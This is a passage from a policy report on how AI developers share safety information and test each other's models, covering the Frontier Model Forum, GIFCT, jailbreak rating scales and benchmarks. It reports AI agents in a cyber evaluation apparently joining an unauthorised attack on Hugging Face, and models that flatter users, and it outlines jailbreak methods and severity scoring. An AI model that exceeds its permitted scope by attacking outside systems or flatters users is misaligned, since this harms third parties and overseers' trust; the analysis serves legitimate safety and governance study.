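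The same testimony gives some evidence of how well the channels have worked. Meserole argued that the latest models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within a year. At the start of 2026 the leading models scored around 80 per cent, and Anthropic later reported 93 per cent for its Mythos model. Yet Meserole said policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low, and that any surprise at the new models should serve as a "wake-up call".

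If the trend was so clear, the Forum and its members had failed to explain it to the people who most needed to know, which is a weakness in the role the Forum chose for itself. Officials are partly responsible, since they could have read the published research, and a secretariat with $3 million a year cannot brief a whole government. But the Forum's six members have large policy departments of their own, and their representatives sit on its board.

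Meserole recommended strengthening existing information channels instead of creating new institutions. This is sensible insofar as trust takes years to build, but it also favours the Forum, which runs one of those channels. He also asked the government for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum's members had signed their information-sharing agreement more than a year earlier, so they were already exchanging sensitive findings when Meserole, their executive director, made this request.

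## Sharing threat information: the Forum's 2025 agreement and the platforms' terrorism database

Social media companies were exchanging threat information years before the Forum's members signed an agreement to do so. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when the terrorist group ISIS was exploiting their services. American and European governments had put pressure on the industry, according to Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024). GIFCT (2025) says the founders saw an even greater need to work together after a gunman livestreamed his attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. GIFCT is now an independent non-profit.

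GIFCT's main technical tool is a shared database of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist images, videos and texts. One company can use it to warn the others about a video without sending them the video.

### How companies share a fingerprint

Naureen Chowdhury Fink, GIFCT's executive director, explains the principle in CTC at West Point's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with a terrorism research centre. In outline, it works like this:

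1. A member finds a terrorist video on its service and runs software that calculates a hash, a short string of digits, from the file.
2. The member adds the hash to the database, with a label for the kind of content. It does not share the video or any private information about the user who posted it.
3. Other members compare the hash with files on their own services.
4. A member that finds a match decides under its own rules what to do with the file.

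In one very simple kind of image hashing, software shrinks a picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each that is darker. A smaller copy of the picture gives nearly the same 64 digits, so the software counts the positions where two hashes differ and declares a match if there are few enough.

Companies have to choose that limit carefully. Suppose the digits of unrelated pictures behave like coin tosses, and the software accepts up to 10 differences. Writing C(64, k) for the number of ways to pick k positions out of 64, the chance that two unrelated pictures match is

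(C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 10)) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million.

The small risk of a false match adds up because the software compares each new picture with every hash in the database. With 2.4 million hashes, about as many as GIFCT holds for all types of content, it would wrongly flag roughly one innocent picture in 42. A limit of 5 differences reduces this to about one in 900,000, but the software then misses more altered copies. Large companies use more sophisticated hashes, but these involve the same trade-off.

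A competitor learns very little from a hash, which contains nothing about a company's users, its recommendation system or its methods for finding terrorist content. Few people choose a video service because it removes ISIS films quickly, so a company also gives up little by helping its competitors do the same. In the sharing example from the first section, c would be little more than the cost of some staff time.

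The members did need to agree on what belongs in the database, which was harder because each defines terrorism differently. Some of the early criteria came from a United Nations sanctions list that largely covered ISIS and al-Qaeda. GIFCT has since added labels for the type of harm and for specific attacks, so members can share the hash of a killer's video even if no government has listed the killer's group. Fink calls this consensus "the great underestimated success" of the work. The consensus resembles the common agenda in the collective impact model, but it covers only the most severe content and lets each company set its own rules for the rest.

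### Size and money

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 2.4 million hashes in the database, including roughly 123,500 that members added during the year. The previous report instead counted distinct images, videos and texts, for a total of 408,000. If GIFCT removed few hashes in 2025, each item had an average of five or six hashes, so the difference between the totals does not mean the database grew sixfold.

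GIFCT also coordinates its members when an attack has a significant online side, for example because the attacker filmed it. It did so 14 times in seven countries in 2025, up from seven times in 2024.

GIFCT is a small organisation. Cause IQ's *Global Internet Forum To Counter Terrorism*, a summary of its tax filings, lists 13 employees in 2023. According to Grantable's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism Inc*, GIFCT received $3.2 million and spent $3.3 million in 2024, when it had 33 members. Its income was close to the Frontier Model Forum's. GIFCT spent more than it received every year from 2022 to 2024, although it cut its spending by about a fifth in 2024. More than half of that cut came from halving its grants to other organisations.

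A shared database is cheap to run because the members find the content, calculate the hashes and act on the matches themselves.

### Members, departures and the board

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. A record seven joined that year, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic. Applicants must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, and publish regular transparency reports. They must also commit to respecting human rights and support civil society groups that oppose extremism.

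The remaining criterion is a desire to explore technical solutions. A company can meet it by expressing interest in the hash database, so GIFCT's criteria do not require members to contribute any hashes. Free-riding does less harm here than in many joint efforts, because a small platform that only uses other companies' hashes still leaves terrorists with one less place to post.

X, formerly Twitter, was the most prominent company to leave. It reduced its content moderation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Some GIFCT members came to believe that X's seat on the board was damaging the group's credibility, according to a Sunday Times report cited by The Jerusalem Post. GIFCT did not publicly expel X, one of its founders. X left in 2025, and GIFCT said the company wanted to focus on its internal trust and safety work. GIFCT had turned down an earlier application from TikTok, but admitted the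 company in 2025 after it had met all the criteria.

X's departure left Meta, Microsoft and YouTube on the board. An early human rights assessment had recommended opening the board to companies other than the founders. The board revised GIFCT's bylaws in 2024, and the members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, ending about eight years in which only the founders held control.

Outsiders advise GIFCT through its Independent Advisory Committee but have no vote. Most of the committee's members come from civil society, with a minority from governments and international bodies, and a government representative can never chair it. The companies, through GIFCT's board, choose who sits on the committee.

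### Entries that outsiders cannot check

A hash protects users and competitors because nobody can see the content from the string of digits. This also means outsiders cannot check whether the database's entries really are terrorist content. One wrong entry could lead several large services to remove the same lawful post, such as news footage of an attack, and the person who posted it might never learn why. In 2020, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements of this kind "content cartels" and wrote about their rise.

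Asked about GIFCT's lack of transparency, Fink pointed to its annual reports, its consultations and its progress on the human rights assessment. These make GIFCT more open, but they do not allow anyone to check an individual database entry. GIFCT also sought advice from a working group and START, a research consortium on terrorism. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes their proposals for making the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025.

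Independent researchers could check the database without publishing it. If members kept copies of the files, researchers could inspect a random sample of 400 entries under a confidentiality agreement and estimate the share that were mistakes to within about 5 percentage points. This would show whether mistakes were rare, though it would not help someone whose post had just been removed.

### What Forum members agreed to share

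The Frontier Model Forum faced a harder version of the same problem, because information about an AI model's weaknesses reveals much more than a hash does. It spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the members could exchange. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025) reports that every member had signed the agreement.

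Before signing the agreement, the Forum's members practised sharing information that was already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them. This was a sensible way to begin because neither company had to reveal anything new to its competitors.

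The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column below adds what each kind of report might give away.

| Category | What it covers | What a competitor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions, including jailbreaks and corrupted training data | Where the safeguards fail, and perhaps how they work |
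| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and the people who may be behind them | Who is attacking the company, and how well it detects them |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously | What an unreleased model can do |

Only Forum members may receive the information for now, although the Forum's mandate extends to sharing with governments and others.

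The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May 2026, lists what recipients may do with the information. They may use it to:

- detect threats and suspicious behaviour;
- test models and strengthen their safeguards;
- fix safety gaps during training;
- find and repair weaknesses in their own systems;
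- plan for incidents;
- carry out safety research and write internal safety policies.

Companies may use shared information only for safety or security, which should make them more willing to report weaknesses. If Anthropic tells Google about a dangerous capability, Google may use the report to design a test but not to improve its product generally. This rule is difficult to enforce because an engineer who learns how a competitor solved a problem will remember it when working on something else. Safety and product quality also overlap. A company that uses a report to make its model refuse dangerous requests more precisely will probably also make it refuse fewer harmless ones, which customers will like.

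The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its three public accounts of the agreement do not describe any audits of how recipients use the information, or any penalty for misusing it.

The agreement also covers only information that a company chooses to share. The public accounts mention no requirement to share a particular finding or a minimum number of findings. In terms of the sharing example, the agreement lowers c, what a company loses by sharing, but does little to raise p, the chance of catching a member that stays silent. Companies have some reason to join the Forum because only members receive the information. However, a member may be able to receive reports without filing any, since the Forum has not published a rule against it.

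### The first year's results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, dated 16 February 2026, reports that members had shared information of the agreed kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says that this information supported members' efforts to make their models safer. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests in biology and computer security that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The May brief goes slightly further and says that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

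These claims are plausible because companies would have little reason to spend a year negotiating an agreement and then ignore it. But the update contains no figures, not even the number of reports. It also doesn't show whether all six members contributed, or include an example of a weakness that one company fixed because of another's warning. One company might have supplied nearly everything, as Olson's theory of small groups would predict, or the exchange might have been fairly equal.

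The Forum could publish some figures without helping attackers:

- how many reports members filed in each category;
- how many members filed at least one;
- the median time between finding a weakness and reporting it;
- the share of reports that led a recipient to change something.

The last two would be the most informative. A large number of reports could mean that members were cooperating well or just sending each other trivia. GIFCT's published figures have the same limitation, since many of the 123,500 new hashes could have never matched anything. But the Forum has not published even that much, so outsiders cannot tell whether sharing is growing or shrinking.

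The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Both would extend the benefits beyond six companies, but each new recipient increases the risk of a leak and may make members more cautious.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the May brief, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law often requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, which is mainly the affected company's responsibility.

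Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that makes its model help with cyberattacks. Warning other developers so that they can check their own models is information sharing. If criminals later use the jailbreak to disable a hospital's computers, closing their accounts and repairing the safeguard is incident response. Notifying a regulator, which the developer must do if the law counts the attack as a serious incident, is incident reporting.

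The Forum argues that mixing these up can make each work less well. If joining a sharing group exposes companies to new reporting duties, they will share less. If the reporting criteria are too broad, regulators will receive so many reports that they may overlook the serious ones. The Forum therefore prefers to handle near misses and early warning signs through voluntary channels. It also warns that requiring reports does not provide the staff to act on them.

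These arguments are sound, but they also suit the Forum's members, because narrow criteria would require them to tell governments less. Five similar near misses at different companies could reveal a serious problem that a regulator ought to know about, even if each may not mean much by itself. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum stated at a workshop of the American standards agency NIST that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It has not announced an exception like INPO's, which covers breaches of federal rules that a plant has failed to report.

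GIFCT's members share information through its database and also have a procedure for responding to attacks jointly, in which they talk to one another while the videos are still spreading. The Forum's agreement lets members prepare for incidents, but the Forum has not described a comparable procedure for handling one together.

### A common competitor

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel involves a commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors training on the three companies' outputs without permission, a practice called adversarial distillation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial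 intelligence companies*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese developers in public. In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. Days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China*. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* names the three as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Both accusations are the American companies' own accounts of their competitors' behaviour.

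Sharing makes sense here because each company sees only what happens on its own service. If Anthropic finds a network of fake accounts, OpenAI can look for the same network among its own customers. Anthropic also benefits directly from sharing, because if it blocks the copying and OpenAI does not, the copier can use OpenAI's models instead and still produce a cheap competitor to both. In the earlier example, by contrast, a company gained by keeping a safety finding to itself.

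Meserole's warning about copies without safeguards also gives the companies a safety argument, since anyone can download and modify most of the Chinese models. But Tech Brew thinks the financial threat probably matters more to them. American officials estimate that adversarial distillation costs the companies billions of dollars a year. Tech Brew calls this lost profit, while The Decoder calls it lost revenue. Those can be very different sums, and neither publication explains the calculation.

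The 2025 agreement does not clearly cover distillation. None of the Forum's public accounts of it gives distillation as an example, although a company could classify it as a threat because it involves unauthorised access. The Forum published a separate brief on adversarial distillation in February 2026. The agreement permits uses for safety and security, not the protection of revenue, so members presumably justify sharing information about distillation by the risk of models without safeguards. They also want assurance that regulators will not treat the sharing as illegal collusion. That concern is understandable, because customers who like cheap Chinese models would be worse off if American companies jointly made those models harder to produce.

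The case shows that fierce competitors can exchange operational information quickly when a company outside the group threatens all of them. It is much weaker evidence that they would share a finding that helps the public if doing so meant losing a commercial advantage. According to the February update, members had also shared jailbreaks, which may be closer to such a case, but without figures it is hard to tell how much advantage they gave up.

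An alliance against a common competitor may also make the Forum's other work harder. Chinese developers could benefit from the Forum's warnings about jailbreaks, but they are unlikely to trust a channel that the American companies use to identify and block them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A serious incident in July 2026 gave the Forum's members an opportunity to use the channel for something other than protecting their commercial interests. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems a few days before. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which were carrying out tasks without constant human direction, were probably responsible. OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning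 and collaboration*, published the same month by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack.

The incident falls within the agreement's third category, which includes offensive cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Between 16 and 20 July, members could have used the channel to ask one another to check whether any of their agents were responsible. After 20 July, OpenAI could have used it to tell the others what had gone wrong in its evaluation, so that they could inspect their own. OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on 26 August, so an early private account could have given the other developers a head start of about five weeks.

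No public record from the Frontier Model Forum shows that any of this happened. As of 10 September 2026, its publications page listed nothing about the incident. The Forum released a brief on security practices for AI agents on 3 June, several weeks before the attack. Its later post introducing a way to rate cyber jailbreaks does not mention the attack.

The members may still have used the channel, since the agreement keeps exchanges confidential, or OpenAI may have telephoned the other companies directly. But the public cannot tell whether the channel worked well or nobody used it. GIFCT publishes how many times it has activated its procedure for attacks and in how many countries, and the Forum could do something similar. A statement that OpenAI had warned the other members, with the date, would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

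The channel was of no use to Hugging Face itself, because the company was not a Forum member and the Forum planned to begin its trial with non-members by approaching other frontier developers, not the companies that their models might harm.

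## Common safety tests: jailbreak ratings, MLCommons and mutual testing

A confidential channel lets one developer tell another about a jailbreak, but they may still disagree about how serious it is. In June 2026, such a disagreement preceded the withdrawal of a leading AI model from the market.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month as a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department then used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from the model. Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access. It had restored the model worldwide by early July.

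The reasons for the directive are much less certain. *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, written a week after the suspension for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, pieced together a timeline from press reports. Government testers had reportedly examined Fable before its release and had not told Anthropic to hold it back. Soon after the release, Amazon researchers got the model to disclose flaws in some software code, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to administration officials on a previously scheduled call, and it alarmed the White House. According to CNAS, officials also heard that several other companies had jailbroken the model.

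An independent security expert did not think Amazon's findings were very important. Transformer wrote that it was still unknown whether the jailbreak was severe, or whether it was a jailbreak at all. It was also unclear whether the administration had acted out of concern for national security, dislike of Anthropic, or both.

Anthropic's rules for Fable show why people could disagree about whether a jailbreak had happened. When Anthropic redeployed Fable, it explained that its safeguards should block the model from finding weaknesses that other widely available models cannot find. It allowed Fable to find easier ones, because defenders need to find and fix them too. The same response from Fable could therefore be a safeguard failure or permitted use, depending on what competing models could do, and nobody could tell which from the response alone.

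Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose information-sharing agreement covers jailbreaks. They therefore had a channel for sharing the finding, but Anthropic wrote when it restored the model that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak was. Transformer cited a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House had begun working on common benchmarks for future cases.

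Outside researchers had met the same problem in less political circumstances. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. He writes that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. With a common scale, developers would at least have to say which part of a severity claim they reject.

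### The Forum's four scores

The Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats in the autumn of 2026. The framework rates successful jailbreaks, and only for cyberattacks. An assessor gives each one four scores from 0 to 3. Kumari's *Explained*, in Business Standard, covered the framework on 9 November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what the lowest and highest scores mean.

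| Category | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
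| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up the jailbreak's severity, and the two ease scores make up its likelihood. The assessor combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating.

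Two invented jailbreaks show why that limit matters. Jailbreak A scores 3 for capability gain and 1 in every other category, so its severity is 3 + 1 = 4, its likelihood is 1 + 1 = 2 and its total is 6. Jailbreak B scores 0 for capability gain and 3 in every other category, so its severity is 0 + 3 = 3, its likelihood is 3 + 3 = 6 and its total is 9. The developer should repair A first, despite B's higher total. However easily attackers can find and use B, it only gives them what they could already get elsewhere, and its zero for capability gain keeps its rating below A's.

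Suppose a second assessor knows less about the tools already on sale to criminals, and gives B a 2 for capability gain. B's total rises to 11 out of 12, and the limit on its rating rises too. A two-point disagreement in one category could move B from the bottom of a repair list to near the top. The dispute over Fable was also largely about capability gain, so people can use the scale to see where they disagree, but not to decide who is right.

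### Will two assessors reach the same rating?

The Frontier Model Forum says it will continue testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk, but its announcement includes no results. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to revise the framework afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

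If two assessors agree on each of four scores 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, all four scores will match in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴). They will agree on the final rating more often, since different scores can lead to the same rating.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Suppose nine in ten jailbreaks are minor, and two careless assessors each rate 90 per cent of cases "low" without looking at them. They will both say "low" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases by chance. The Forum would learn more by reporting agreement on serious jailbreaks separately, because a wrong rating does the most harm in those cases.

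The choice of assessor also matters. A developer has a reason to underrate jailbreaks of its own model, while a competitor or a researcher hoping for a reward has a reason to overrate them. In the most useful trial, the developer concerned, another member and an outside expert would rate the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores. If the developer's scores were consistently lower, the Forum would know that members should not rate their own cases.

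### A baseline that moves

Assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's post, which includes a draft severity scale, gives the example of Log4Shell, a well-known weakness in widely used software. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, attackers would have gained a great advantage. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

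This makes sense for a team deciding what to repair first, but it is less satisfactory as a measure of how safe the industry is. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that model, and jailbreaking other developers' models adds less to what they can already do. The other developers' ratings then improve even though the total risk has risen. A body that wanted to track the total risk would therefore also have to record what attackers can do with any available model.

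Anthropic's scale closely resembles the Forum's, and also scores capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. SecurityBrief UK reported on it on 3 July, months before the Forum's release. Anthropic had worked on it with companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected partners access to Mythos. Its levels run from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The two scales differ mainly in how much judgement they allow. Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor may raise the calculated level, for example when no repair is in sight, but may never lower it. A developer therefore can't argue a bad result down after the scoring, but could still choose low scores to begin with.

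Tom's Hardware noticed the resemblance but could not confirm that the Forum's framework came from Anthropic's draft. The Forum's announcement does not mention Fable, so the suspension may not have caused the framework. The announcement quotes supportive executives from every Forum member except Meta, or five of the six. Meta's absence does not mean that it objects, but the framework would be less useful as a common measure if any member did not apply it.

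The announcement does not require members to use the rating scale or publish ratings. If members used it inside the Forum's confidential channel, the Forum could report how many jailbreaks they had shared at each level without describing any of them.

### MLCommons and its hidden questions

The Forum's framework describes individual successful attacks, while MLCommons, the technical consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how often attacks succeed. MLCommons began with tests of computing speed and has more than 125 members and affiliates, including chip makers, AI developers and universities. It has paid staff, but working groups drawn from its member organisations develop the tests. Google, Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and several universities contributed experts to the group that developed its safety benchmark, AILuminate, so some companies help write a test that will be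 used on their own models.

MLCommons launched version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. For each category, MLCommons wrote prompts that might draw a harmful answer. Developers can use about 12,000 of the prompts for practice, and another 12,000 are hidden.

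The hidden prompts make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. If developers had all 24,000, a company could teach its model to refuse those particular requests without teaching it much about similar ones. Hiding half of them also helps MLCommons detect tuning, because a model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones has probably learned the practice set. But the two sets cover the same hazards in the same style, so a company can still prepare its model for the kind of prompt it expects.

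Software then judges whether each answer breaks MLCommons's written rules, and MLCommons converts the share of bad answers into one of five grades. It compares most systems with a reference, based on fairly safe small models that anyone could obtain in late 2024:

- Excellent: fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers break the rules.
- Very good: the system gives fewer than half as many bad answers as the reference.
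- Good: it gives between half and one and a half times as many.
- Fair: it gives up to three times as many.
- Poor: it gives more than three times as many.

For example, if the reference gave bad answers to 2 per cent of the prompts, a system with 0.8 per cent would be "very good" and one with 5 per cent would be "fair". No system received the top grade at the launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, Google's small Gemma 2 and a Microsoft Phi model were rated very good, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model were rated good. Only OLMo, a research model that the Allen Institute for AI had not designed for safety, was rated poor. These models are long out of date, but the grades show that a consortium that included some of these companies was willing to rank their products in public.

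### Testing models under attack

Ordinary harmful requests are an easy test for a well-trained model. In October 2025 MLCommons added version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security*, a paper by Goel, Parrish and colleagues from about 30 organisations, describes the benchmark's two-part procedure.

Testers first put a plain harmful request to the model and record whether it answers safely. An attack generator then turns the same request into many disguised versions, for instance through role-play, translation or a longer conversation, and the testers record the answers again. A separate model judges each answer. MLCommons explains that this judge also sees the original request, because the disguise could otherwise hide what the answer was about.

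MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safety score on plain requests − safety score under attack

MLCommons found that all 39 models tested did worse under attack than on plain requests. A gap of one point would count the same as a gap of thirty, so this result doesn't show that all 39 were easy to break.

The gap can also make an unsafe model look safer than it is. A model that falls from 98 per cent safe answers to 85 per cent under attack has a gap of 13 points. One that falls from 60 per cent to 55 has a gap of only 5 points, but it gives unsafe answers far more often in both conditions. Buyers therefore need to see the score under attack as well as the gap.

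A good safety report would give the failure rate and the severity of the worst failures. Neither MLCommons's measure nor the Forum's supplies both, so each body could learn from the other's method. A model might resist 99.9 per cent of MLCommons's attacks and still have one weakness that the Forum would rate as critical, while another might fail often but reveal only what a search engine would.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

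In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, without forming a consortium. On 27 August they published their results in parallel, as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. The companies gave each other access through their developer interfaces and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

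OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions but also got more of them wrong.

Anthropic judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave detailed help when testers simulated requests for misuse, including drug synthesis and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or endorse their mistaken beliefs.

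Both companies published findings that made their own models look bad or a competitor's look good. The arrangement made this easier, because a company that embarrassed the other could expect the same in return. It also uncovered weaknesses that a company might miss with its own tests, because its staff have often used those tests while training the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not rank the models. OpenAI said exact comparison would be unfair because each company knew its own models better than the other's and had different access to them. Anthropic's scenarios were simulated, so they did not show how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The companies had also relaxed safeguards that would have stopped some of the harmful answers in a finished product.

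The results on invented facts show why testers need to agree on the penalty for a wrong answer before they rank models. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a cautious model gets 25 right and 5 wrong and declines the rest, while a bolder one gets 50 right and 40 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points, the cautious model scores 25 − 5w and the bolder one 50 − 40w, so the cautious model wins if w is above about 0.71. A company that sells medical advice might set w at 5 and one that sells a brainstorming tool might set it at 0.2, so the two could honestly rank the same models in opposite orders.

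TechCrunch reported that soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two matters were unrelated. Even so, a company usually tests a rival's model with the rival's permission, which the rival can withdraw.

Mutual testing also takes more work in a larger group. If each of the Forum's six members tested every other member's models, there would be 6 × 5 = 30 sets of tests, and 15 pairs of companies would have to negotiate access. A shared testing team would need six agreements and could use the same tests on every member's models. In the pilot, two competitors managed without a secretariat, but six would save a good deal of trouble by having one.

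### Who writes the test and who sees the result

The Appia Foundation, founded in June 2026 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, wants third parties to do more of the checking. OpenAI, one of Appia's founders, explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications. An outside assessor could then check whether a product meets them, and a customer or another country's regulator could reuse the result. OpenAI also wants assessors to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, since any of these can change a score. Appia will need to avoid the weakness of Responsible Care's certificates, which a company could earn without polluting less.

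An outside body can also test models without asking the developers to agree on anything. The security company Gray Swan does this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own benchmarks, runs them on new releases and says it publishes every result. It keeps the questions private so that they do not end up in anyone's training data. In November 2026 it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 per cent of the time, against 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 69 per cent chance (1 − 0.943²⁰) of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon, and about a 25 per cent chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, but safeguards that rarely fail on a single attempt may still offer little protection against repeated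 ones.

| Test | Who sets it | Who runs it | Who sees the result | Can a developer tune its model to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's jailbreak rating | The Forum, with experts from its members | Anyone who assesses a jailbreak, including the model's owner | The assessor decides | It can repair a known jailbreak, or score it leniently |
| AILuminate safety grades | MLCommons working groups, which include some developers | MLCommons | The public | Easily for the practice prompts, less so for the hidden ones |
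| 2025 mutual tests | The company doing the testing | The same company | The public, after both companies publish | Not for models already released, but possibly for later ones |
| Appia's planned checks | Appia, whose founders include OpenAI | Outside assessors | Customers and regulators, if the assessor's client shares it | It will know the criteria in advance |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | The public | With difficulty, because the questions are private |

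Gray Swan's results are the hardest for a developer to influence, but they arrive after the model's public release. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation or a legal duty to submit it. After the Fable suspension, one member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, said he was preparing a bill to create such a duty. Until such a law passes, a coalition of developers could offer access to every member's next model before release, which an outside tester cannot obtain alone. The Forum's framework does not provide for this, and the companies in the 2025 exercise tested only models already on sale.

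## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver to slow AI development

A shared test can show how dangerous a model is, but each developer still decides alone how fast to build the next one. In the second half of 2026, employees of the leading companies, and then several of their chief executives, said the industry might have to slow down together. An agreement between competitors to do so would face close scrutiny under American antitrust law.

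### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

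Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also supported the letter as a company, saying in a statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

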